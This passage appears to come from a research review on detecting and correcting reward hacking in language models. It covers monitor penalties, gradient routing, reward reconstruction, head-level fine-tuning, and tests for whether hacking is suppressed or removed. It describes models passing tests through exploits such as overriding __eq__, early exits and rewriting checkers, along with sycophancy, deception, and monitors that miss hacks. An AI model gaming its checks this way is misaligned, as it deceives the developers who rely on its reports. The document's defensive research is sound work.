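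Wong and colleagues also built a medical chat task in which the proxy is agreement with the user. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. After they lowered the monitor's threshold, added easier problems and used a stronger judge, the penalties cut the rate of sycophantic answers by 23.2 percentage points without reducing accuracy. This brought the rate to about that of a model trained without the flawed reward. Discarding attempts flagged by a probe worked almost as well. In a task where the model could earn more by inventing biographical facts, the improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 percentage points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. They conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, which presumably refers to all three tasks together.

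A developer can also weaken the update from a suspicious attempt. Wu and Tang reduced each attempt's advantage according to its projection onto their shortcut direction, either by multiplying by a discount or by subtracting a fixed amount. Both versions substantially reduced hacking in Qwen3 models while recovering coding performance. The discount worked better because it removes more from the high-reward hacks that drive training and leaves low-reward attempts almost unchanged. For instance, halving rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 removes 1.75 and 0.25, whereas subtracting 1 removes the same amount from both. Capping activations along the same direction had left much of the hacking in place, so a direction can be more useful for choosing which attempts to learn from than for editing activations.

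The easiest way to prevent hacking may be to clean the data before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained a model to imitate data that contained a small number of cheats. Penalties during reinforcement learning then brought its hack rate below 20%. When they instead removed the cheats before the imitation stage, hacking stayed near zero throughout and the true reward reached about 0.78. Prompts that changed how the model interpreted the task reduced hacking faster than penalties did, but lowered honest performance more. All of these methods used some access to the true reward or to labels for hacks.

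### Training on a reconstructed reward

A developer who finds the problem after training can continue training on a better reward. The most direct choice is the intended reward, where practical, although the hack may return if the model trains on the proxy again. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) proposes a method for developers who have neither the intended reward nor the original reward model. The method reconstructs the reward from the model's behaviour, removes the parts associated with hacking, and retrains the model.

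Let $\pi_0$ be the model before preference training and $\pi_E$ the model after it. In the ideal solution that Shapira and colleagues use in their sycophancy formula, training raises the probability of an answer in proportion to the exponential of its reward. Working backwards, and measuring the reward in suitable units, gives

$$R(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x),$$

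where $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. To estimate $R$, the researchers show a separate reward network one answer from $\pi_E$ and four from $\pi_0$, and train it to give the answer from $\pi_E$ the highest score. The term $Z(x)$ cancels in this comparison.

They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. New models trained from $\pi_0$ on the reconstructed reward behaved much like the originals, and their answers won between 45.8% and 49.2% of direct comparisons.

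The next step splits the reward into features. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, analyses the layer just before the score. The reward then becomes a sum,

$$\hat R(x, y) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x, y) + c,$$

in which $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer and $\omega_i$ is its effect on the score. To find the features behind hacking, the researchers need a set of labelled hacks, about 100 to 500 of them. If $\bar H_i$ is a feature's average contribution to these hacks, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its contribution to answers in general, its hacking score is

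$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

They flag a feature if it raises the reward on hacks and $H_i$ exceeds 2. Suppose a padding feature usually contributes 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and contributes 0.5 on hacks. Its score is $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.1 = 3$, so they flag it. A helpfulness feature that usually contributes 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and contributes 2.1 on hacks scores only 0.125. They don't flag it, even though it adds more to the reward than padding does, because its contribution on hacks is close to its usual one.

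The flagged features add up to $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$ and the others to $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$. The researchers then corrected the model in four ways. The table gives the gap between proxy and intended reward in a synthetic experiment, and the rate at which the model refused harmless requests in another:

| Training after diagnosis | Gap between proxy and intended reward | Refusals of harmless requests |
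|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Maximise $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Maximise $\hat R_{\text{clean}} - \eta \hat R_{\text{hack}}$ | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Maximise $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ with a limit on the average $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$ | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Imitate the model's own best answers by the penalised score | 0.71 | 11.5% |

In the penalised score, $\eta$ is the penalty strength, not the step size. The intended reward rose from 3.52 to between 4.12 and 4.38, so the gap did not shrink only because the proxy reward fell. The best alternative that did not use the features left a gap of 1.08. The refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at about 90%.

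The method's own mathematics suggests why penalising the hacking features worked better than ignoring them. The first three methods also penalise distance from $\pi_E$, which already hacks. If that penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal result of maximising $\hat R_{\text{clean}}$ is proportional to $\pi_E\, e^{\hat R_{\text{clean}}/\beta}$. Two answers with the same clean reward therefore keep the relative probabilities that the hacking model gave them. Subtracting $\hat R_{\text{hack}}$ removes this inherited preference. If the original training used the same $\beta$, and $\eta = 1$, then

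$$\pi_E\, e^{(\hat R_{\text{clean}} - \hat R_{\text{hack}})/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{2\hat R_{\text{clean}}/\beta},$$

and the hacking term cancels exactly. Real training only approximates this, and merely ignoring the features still closed two thirds of the gap.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues claim that the corrected models stay within 3% of the original's general capabilities, but they publish no table of capabilities after correction. The scores they do report, for general knowledge and arithmetic, are for the models trained on the full reconstructed reward to check its accuracy, so they don't establish the claim.

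The method needs labelled hacks, so it is also limited to problems that a developer has already noticed. A feature such as length may be useful in some answers and padding in others, and penalising it would affect both. The features belong to the separate reward network, so they don't show which heads or MLPs in the language model produce the hacks. Still, the results are good evidence that training can correct proxy reliance after it has developed.

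### Updating only chosen heads

Further training can also damage unrelated abilities. One response is to freeze most of the model and update only the components $S$ that seem responsible for the unwanted behaviour:

$$\theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_S} \mathcal L, \qquad \theta_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on examples of good behaviour. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried this on sycophancy. They asked chat models questions, objected to the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and used patching to find the heads that contributed most to an apology. They then trained those heads on conversations in which the model kept its correct answers and revised its wrong ones, which is post-hoc correction because the models were already sycophantic.

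| Weights trained in Llama-2-13B | Challenges met without an apology | Correct answers kept | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | Not reported |
| Small added matrices across the network (LoRA) | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |

Training the selected 4% of heads worked at least as well as training everything, and it did not harm arithmetic. Training random heads instead produced over 80% of the improvement on both measures of sycophancy, which is a strong reason not to conclude that sycophancy is located in the selected heads. A head can learn to correct the behaviour whether or not it contributed much to it. Training the selected heads did preserve more correct answers than training random ones, and the difference was larger than the usual variation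 between random sets. However, accuracy before the challenge was 47.0% with the selected heads and 49.5% with the random ones.

LoRA also protected arithmetic, so choosing heads was not necessary for that either. Both methods limit how much the model can change, which may matter more than which weights change. Chen, Huang and colleagues also trained the selected heads together with one MLP. This reduced apologies further, but accuracy before the challenge was 3.4 points lower than with the selected heads alone. They did not train MLPs alone with a matched number of weights, so the experiment can't show that attention is the better place for a correction.

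The correction was also mostly limited to how the model responded when challenged on an answer. On survey questions where sycophancy meant matching the user's stated views, training only the selected heads lowered the sycophancy rate from 83.5% to just 81.3%, and training all the weights lowered it to 80.7%.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the procedure on a model with 576 heads, training the 32 that patching ranked highest. On one test, sycophancy fell from 24% to 3%. Zeroing the selected heads left a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 after zeroing 32 random heads. This comparison supports the ranking, but it only tests the effect of removing heads. Testing whether the correction has to take place in the selected heads would require training random ones, as in the 2024 study.

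Whole attention heads may be the wrong unit to update. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces and found attention computations that span several heads. Updating one head would then change only part of a computation, and might also change parts of others. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons, though correcting reward hacking in a large model would be much harder. Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes stabilising vulnerable circuits while a reward model trains, but reports no experiments.

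### Routing hacks into removable weights

Gradient routing lets a developer decide in advance where in its weights a model will learn a behaviour, instead of searching for those weights afterwards. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 and, in reinforcement learning, tested it on a tiny gridworld agent. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reward hacking in language models.

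They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every MLP, one to keep and one to delete after training. Both sets are active when the model attempts a task. If a monitor flags the attempt as a hack, only the removable set learns from it. Writing $\theta_K$ for the weights to keep, $\theta_D$ for the weights to delete, and $L_{\text{ok}}$ and $L_{\text{flag}}$ for the losses on unflagged and flagged attempts, the gradients are

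$$g_K = \nabla_{\theta_K}\left(L_{\text{ok}} + L_{\text{anchor}}\right), \qquad g_D = \nabla_{\theta_D}\left(L_{\text{ok}} + 2L_{\text{flag}}\right).$$

The anchor loss $L_{\text{anchor}}$ comes from a task without the loophole, on which the model trains with the removable set switched off so that it learns to work without that set. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which would cancel much of the difference that the factors 0 and 2 create. Ward and colleagues therefore estimate the size from the gradient before routing.

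In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, and could cheat by replacing the checker with one that always passes, deleting one of its rules, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor was deliberately limited to detecting the first cheat. With a penalty, the model stopped using that cheat but deleted a rule in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, it used the detected cheat in up to 38% of its attempts while both sets of neurons were active, and deleting the removable set reduced all cheating to nearly zero. In a version where cheating was impossible, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model.

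A control version in which both sets learned from every attempt still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the routing itself mattered, not just the loss of some neurons. One likely reason the other cheats never appeared is that the first already earned the full reward, so the model gained nothing by exploring them.

Routing can fail if the model cheats on every attempt, because there are then no honest solutions to train the weights that will be kept. Useful skills can also end up in the removable weights, because unflagged attempts update both sets. Leaving out the anchor task reduced performance to near zero in two of six toy environments but made no significant difference in the puzzles.

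In a larger experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Each method had only one training run. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, so the benefit in ordinary use is unclear.

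In these experiments, all the new neurons were in MLPs, and deleting them removed the cheating. So training can make a model hack through changes outside attention, although attention heads still have to bring the relevant parts of the prompt to the MLPs. But the method determined where the new neurons went, so their location does not show where ordinary training would have put the same behaviour.

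### Removing a direction during training

The remaining kind of gradient edit tries to stop training from moving the model in a particular direction. A two-parameter example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a model's tendency to hack depends on two weights:

$$s = a + 0.5\,b.$$

The weight $a$ multiplies a feature present in every problem with a loophole, and $b$ multiplies a feature present in half of them. Hacking earns reward, so training follows the gradient $(1, 0.5)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 to $a$ and 0.05 to $b$, which raises $s$ by 0.125. Starting from zero, $s$ reaches 5 after 40 steps.

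A developer who has identified $a$ as the hacking weight removes its direction from the gradient, which leaves $(0, 0.5)$. Only $b$ changes, and $s$ rises by 0.025 per step. After 200 steps the model reaches the same tendency to hack, but $a$ is still zero, so an audit of $a$ alone would not detect the problem.

In general, removing a direction $u$ of length 1 from a gradient $g$ leaves $g - (u \cdot g)\,u$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two, progress slows to $1 - \cos^2\varphi$ of its original rate. In the example this is 0.2, so training takes five times as long. Progress stops only if $u$ points exactly along the gradient. Removing the direction $(1, 0.5)$ would stop it, but if the intended task depended on $a$ alone, this would also remove 80% of the progress on that task. In a real network the gradient has billions of entries and changes from one problem to the next, so an exact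 match is unlikely.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method for training on fixed examples, removes a direction from the activations instead. During training, a chosen layer passes on $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ in place of $h$, the same edit that researchers apply to finished models. Later layers can't use the concept that $u$ represents, and the gradient that flows back through this point has no component along $u$. After training, the developer stops applying the projection. The method needs a direction for the concept but no labels for individual examples. It is most promising when the model can fit the examples in more than one way and removing the concept makes the unwanted way harder to learn than the intended one.

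If the examples reward the proxy, the projection has the same weakness as the two-parameter example, because the model can represent the hack along other directions. Reinforcement learning probably makes this problem worse than training on a fixed dataset does, because a model that finds another route to the reward then produces more examples of it.

Preventative steering adds a hacking direction during training and removes it afterwards, to reduce how much training pushes the weights towards hacking. In the puzzle experiment by Ward and colleagues, this reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with routing.

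Weight arithmetic can use gradients without following them on the model to be corrected. A developer trains one copy on examples of the desired behaviour and another on examples of its opposite, then adds a multiple of the difference to the original weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + k\,(\theta_{\text{good}} - \theta_{\text{bad}}).$$

This post-hoc correction requires contrasting examples but no knowledge of which components matter. The subtraction cancels changes that both copies share, such as learning the format of the examples. It keeps every other difference between the two datasets, so if the honest programs are also longer, the edit may lengthen the model's programs. The strength $k$ is also hard to choose, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. If an edit removes half of the hacks, doubling $k$ may remove the rest, or it may damage the model's programming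 ability first.

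## Whether a correction removes the proxy or suppresses it

Researchers usually judge a correction by the hack rate soon afterward. A low rate can mean that the model has lost something it needs in order to hack, or that it could still hack but doesn't under the test conditions. In the second case, it may start again after a little more training, with a different kind of prompt, or when the tests change.

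Removing a coding model's ability to hack its reward is rarely a sensible goal. A model can make a Python object equal to everything by redefining its `__eq__` method, and any model that writes Python well has to know what that method does. It is more useful to compare the corrected model with one that never trained on the flawed reward. The correction has removed the reliance on the proxy if the two models behave alike in later training and under new conditions. If the corrected model takes up hacking much more easily than the other, the correction has only suppressed the reliance.

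### What the model learns before it hacks

Beigi and colleagues measured how much a model learns about the proxy before it starts hacking often. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 3,200 programming problems, using the share of incomplete tests passed as the proxy reward. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran. The model saw only the problem statements. By the end of training, it hacked about 65% of the time, and its pass rate on the complete tests had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%.

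At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the researchers asked the model three questions about the same set of problems and candidate solutions: whether the solution was correct, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and whether some specific mechanism would let it pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also fitted a residual-stream direction to the ability each question tested and tracked how far the activations pointed along it.

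| | Step at which it appears in the answers | Step at which it appears in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining an exploit | 103 | 96 |
| Sustained hacking | 164 | – |

The exact gaps depend on the thresholds. The researchers date each ability from when its score crosses 0.25, and sustained hacking from the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 0.25. Ability scores and hack rates are different quantities, so using the same threshold doesn't make them comparable.

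A forecasting test is more convincing. The researchers combined the three abilities into one recognition score and compared checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. The score was the share of a fixed set of hacks on which the model scored at least 4 for all three questions. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% if the recognition score was low and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low recognition scores reached only 25%, so a developer using the current hack rate alone would have misjudged which of these last two groups would hack more.

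However, the question about exploits includes a solution that already contains one. A model could explain why that solution passes without being able to invent it, and a careful code reviewer would also score highly. In other models, higher recognition scores do not always accompany more hacking. After the same training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest recognition score (0.82) in a comparison of models of similar size, but it hacked less (48%) than the other instruction-tuned models.

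To test whether these abilities contribute to hacking, the researchers removed all three directions from the residual stream while the model wrote programs. This cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and hardly changed coding accuracy without an evaluator. Removing a direction for coding success lowered that accuracy from 0.61 to 0.44, so the drop in hacking doesn't come from general damage to the model's programming ability. Adding the three directions increased hacking.

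The edit suppressed programs that passed the incomplete tests and part of the complete ones, so the directions seem to influence how the model writes for its tests in general, including when it isn't cheating. The rise in ordinary failures noted earlier would not be a serious defect on its own, because an honest attempt at a problem the model can't solve should fail. Like capping and steering, this edit acts only while the model runs, so it can't show that a correction has removed anything.

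### Switching the reward

The strongest evidence of suppression comes from changing the reward midway through training. At about step 180, when the model hacked 40% of the time and had a recognition score of 0.74, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each one with a different reward.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on the intended reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. Its recognition score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, the researchers switched this copy back to the original flawed tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

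This sevenfold difference exaggerates the effect of the model's earlier hacking. The original run started from a model with no reinforcement learning on these problems, while the rebound started from one that had trained for 260 steps. A fairer baseline would be a model that trained on the intended reward for 260 steps and was then trained against the flawed tests for the first time.

The forecasting results offer a rough substitute. In the original run, checkpoints that rarely hacked but had high recognition scores reached a hack rate of 37% within 20 steps. The corrected model also rarely hacked and had a high recognition score, and it passed a 25% hack rate at about the same speed. The intended reward seems to have returned the model to roughly its state just before hacking took off, which was still far from its starting state.

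It isn't surprising that the recognition score survived, since judging correctness helps a model write correct programs and the intended reward doesn't penalise recognising an exploit without using it. However, the score dropped to about 0.15 over 70 steps in a copy that received random rewards. Random rewards may have weakened other abilities too, so it would help to know how well that copy could still program.

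Three other copies each trained on tests with two of the three loopholes closed. After 60 steps, they were exploiting the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of their attempts, depending on the loophole, and it accounted for 85% to 91% of their hacks. Scores for explaining that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. Closing known loopholes can therefore teach a model to use one that developers have missed.

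A model may stop hacking for a while even without any correction. Wu and Tang's two small models tried from the first step to rewrite the tests, but mostly failed because their own programs couldn't pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they attempted honest solutions instead. Then they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. A developer who measured the hack rate at step 20 might have thought the hacking was going away without intervention.

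The models seem to have gone back to hacking because they earned too little reward from solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, the honest phase became shorter. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, although Llama-3.2-3B did. A corrected model might therefore stay honest if later training uses easy problems and relapse if it uses hard ones.

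### Facts that survive an edit

Research on editing facts has found a similar gap between what a model outputs and what remains inside it. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT change MLP weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual prompt, like a different name after "The President of the United States is". The standard test is whether the model gives the new answer, and after these edits it almost always does.

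Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested edited models by putting extra text before the prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with one method, gave the new answer to every plain prompt but gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came first. That percentage is too high for edits in general, because the researchers kept only facts for which a prefix had already brought back the old answer in an edited model.

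They traced part of the relapse to attention heads in later layers. In a model edited with ROME, zeroing the heads that wrote the old answer most strongly lowered that answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. But the prefixes refer directly to the old answer, and often name it, so the heads may have copied the name from the prompt instead of helping the model recall a stored fact. A prefix about some third person would help distinguish these explanations.

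Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, recovered old facts without giving the model such a hint. They trained a single mask that sets the same weights in an edited MLP matrix to zero for every edit. After training on 3,000 edits, the mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the matrix's weights and made three models prefer the old answer for 68% to 82% of unseen edits. In GPT-2 XL with ROME edits, the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's 77% of the time.

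The training and test edits covered the same ten relations, so the mask could have learned to favour common answers to some extent. It could hardly have stored the answers for 1,700 unseen facts, though. Most of the old facts must have survived the edit. For ROME, the form of the edit makes this easy to understand. It adds a simple matrix to the existing weights,

$$W' = W + a b^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors calculated for the new fact. All of $W$ is still in the sum, and subtracting $ab^{\top}$ would restore the original model exactly.

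Attention has the opposite role in this study. After an edit, later attention layers contributed much more to the score of the new answer, and the mask removed most of that increase. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits work by making later layers attend too much to the edited signal, which hides the old fact. But a head's measured contribution can also grow because the values it reads are larger, even if its attention pattern stays the same. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was 35 times its usual size, so the heads may have passed on a larger signal without attending to it more.

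If attention heads pass on whatever earlier layers and the prompt supply, they could restore an old fact in one experiment and help hide it in another. Neither result would then show that attention stores the fact or is the right place to edit.

Like an edit, a correction for reward hacking can score almost perfectly on the usual measure while the old behaviour remains recoverable, and only trying to recover that behaviour reveals this. A correction could therefore be tested the way Holmov and colleagues tested edits, by training a single mask over the correction's weight changes and checking whether the mask restores hacking on unseen tasks.

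When a developer replaces an outdated fact, the old answer is no longer useful for that question, but a reward hack depends on knowledge of programming and testing that the model should keep. Finding that knowledge after a correction is therefore weaker evidence of failure than finding an old fact after an edit. Another difference is that ROME calculates one change to one matrix, whereas retraining on an intended reward can change weights throughout the network over many steps. We therefore can't infer from a result about ROME how thoroughly such retraining removes a proxy.

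### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can cause this when graders reward incorrect answers. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, checkpoints with higher recognition scores also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming (rank correlation 0.87). Both measures rose during training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

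The usual remedy is further training on examples of good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o models that had learned to write insecure code and had become broadly misaligned. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. But when a system prompt told them to format their answers as Python strings, a format that resembled the insecure-code training data, 0.41% of their answers to the same questions were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt.

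The total was 2,400 answers (100 to each question from each of three training runs), so 0.41% is about ten answers. The original GPT-4o gave none. This is reasonable evidence that the later training removed nearly all of the problem but left some of it behind.

Mixing the two kinds of data from the start was much less effective. When insecure code made up 20% of a mixed dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. The model had probably learned to associate the bad behaviour with coding, because the harmless examples were all conversations. The same thing could happen to a model that learns to hack in coding environments and receives its safety training mostly as chat. However, these experiments trained the model to imitate insecure code and did not involve reinforcement learning or reward hacking.

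The choice of examples for the later training also matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) started with a Qwen model that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. A short round of training on corrected medical answers reduced misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. Corrected answers to new medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original ones. Epifano also cites a suggestion by Wang and colleagues that repairing a model with data from a different domain mainly suppresses the misalignment.

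If the same is true of reward hacking, honest solutions to problems with loopholes should correct a model better than general conversation does. But Epifano measured misalignment on a standard set of 56 questions, and the Python prompt shows that a model can do well on such questions and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its earlier training.

### Tests of removal

These experiments suggest four tests for a correction. Each needs a comparison with a model that never hacked, because even that model would not score zero on all four.

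| Test | What to do | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train on the flawed reward again and count the steps until sustained hacking | A model with equal training on the intended reward and no history of hacking |
| Changed evaluator | Close the known loopholes and offer a different one | The uncorrected model with the same evaluator |
| New tasks | Use unfamiliar tasks, and ordinary questions with cues from the original training | The model before it trained on the proxy |
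| Fresh probes | Fit new probes to the corrected model and question it directly about exploits | The same probes and questions on a model that never hacked |

The comparison matters most for retraining, since enough training can teach almost any capable model to hack. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it in coding environments with loopholes, and it learned to hack anyway.

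A second experiment rewarded models for harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through, the models with rule training gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The delay was about as long for a model whose rules did not mention harm. A delay in relearning can therefore come from the extra training in general, and doesn't prove that a correction removed the targeted behaviour.

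Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter models that gave false answers under pressure, for instance when a system prompt told them to agree with the user. Their correction cut the rate of these answers on new questions from at least 50% to 2.5% or less. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers could then restore most of the deception. The same kind of training had much less effect on questions where the original model had resisted the pressure.

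Some relearning is unavoidable. If $L$ is the loss on honest answers and $g_D$ is the gradient of the loss on deceptive ones, a small relearning step of size $\eta$ changes $L$ by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, \nabla L \cdot g_D.$$

Honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt compete for probability, so their gradients tend to point in opposite directions. When they do, their product is negative and the loss on honest answers rises, whatever the model's history. The old deceptions came back more easily than new ones formed, which suggests that a trace remains. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have resisted pressure on questions where it was more certain of the answer, and those answers would be harder to change anyway.

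Tang and Khanna made a correction withstand the ten-step attack by simulating the attack during training, but the resulting model used its context less effectively. A developer therefore has to weigh resistance to relearning against this loss, based on how likely anyone is to retrain the model.

A changed evaluator must still offer some way to cheat, or the hack rate is zero by design. Wu and Tang met this basic requirement by measuring hacking with tests the model could rewrite, and they measured programming ability with the tests protected. A stricter evaluation would offer a loophole that the correction did not cover. For example, the penalised model in the puzzle experiment by Ward and colleagues gave up the cheat that the monitor could detect but kept deleting rules from the checker.

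A correction can look better or worse than it is, depending on which new tasks are used to test it. After Khursheed and colleagues trained their models in hackable coding environments, the models hacked on impossible coding problems despite their rules, but they still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks with exploitable grading. Some of the protection therefore survived, though less than the writing results alone would suggest and more than the coding results alone would.

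These tasks should also include legitimate uses of the cue. Tang and Khanna found that some corrections worked by teaching the model to ignore its system prompt. The model stopped deceiving users, but it also stopped following harmless instructions and keeping secrets it was supposed to keep. This did not show up in the deception rate or in standard ability tests.

Developers should count hacks with the intended tests rather than a monitor wherever possible. Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by the models with rule training than of those by the original model. A measured fall in hacking could therefore come from the monitor missing more hacks.

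Probes are the easiest of these tests to misread. A probe trained before the correction may fail afterwards because the correction moved the information to another direction, so the probe needs to be refitted. But a refitted probe that succeeds doesn't prove that the correction failed. Wu and Tang's "shortcut" direction existed before reinforcement learning and had a cosine of at least 0.99 with the directions they found afterwards, whether or not the model had learned to hack. A probe would therefore find it even in a model that hasn't learned to hack.

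In Tang and Khanna's corrected models, probes could still detect the pressure to deceive. If anything, this is a good sign, because a model has to represent an instruction to decline it. A more informative test would be to add the direction to the activations and measure whether this makes the corrected model hack more readily than a model that never hacked. Direct questions are also useful, because they can elicit explanations that are missing from the model's written reasoning. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, this was true of nearly a third of the exploit explanations elicited.

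### When suppression is enough

A developer who will never train the model again may not need to remove the proxy. After training on the intended reward, the model in Beigi and colleagues' study could still explain most of the exploits it saw, but it hacked only 3% of the time. Knowledge of exploits is also useful for legitimate tasks, such as finding weaknesses in someone else's tests. Trying to erase it could damage the model's programming ability for little benefit. The fast rebound in hacking would not matter, because the model would never be trained on the flawed reward again.

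This is a good argument for a model with fixed weights in familiar conditions, but a suppressed behaviour can return even if nobody trains the model again. Dubiński and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and Xie and colleagues only added text to the question. An agent that works for hours will also meet combinations of errors, tests and instructions that no evaluation included.

Selection is another route. Suppose a search procedure generates 20 programs for each problem and keeps the one with the highest score on the visible tests. With a hack rate of 3% per attempt, and treating the attempts as independent, the chance that at least one of them is a hack is

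$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46.$$

If none of the honest programs passes, the search will keep the hack. The lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench* displaced an honest program this way, without any training. A hack rate that is acceptable for single attempts may be much too high for a system that makes many attempts and keeps the best.

The model's weights may also change after the correction. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and companies often continue training their own models to add new skills. If that training uses imperfect tests, the developer needs to know how quickly hacking returns. The hack rate before training doesn't show this, so the developer would have to measure it by training a copy of the model, ideally with the same kinds of tests and problems as the planned training.
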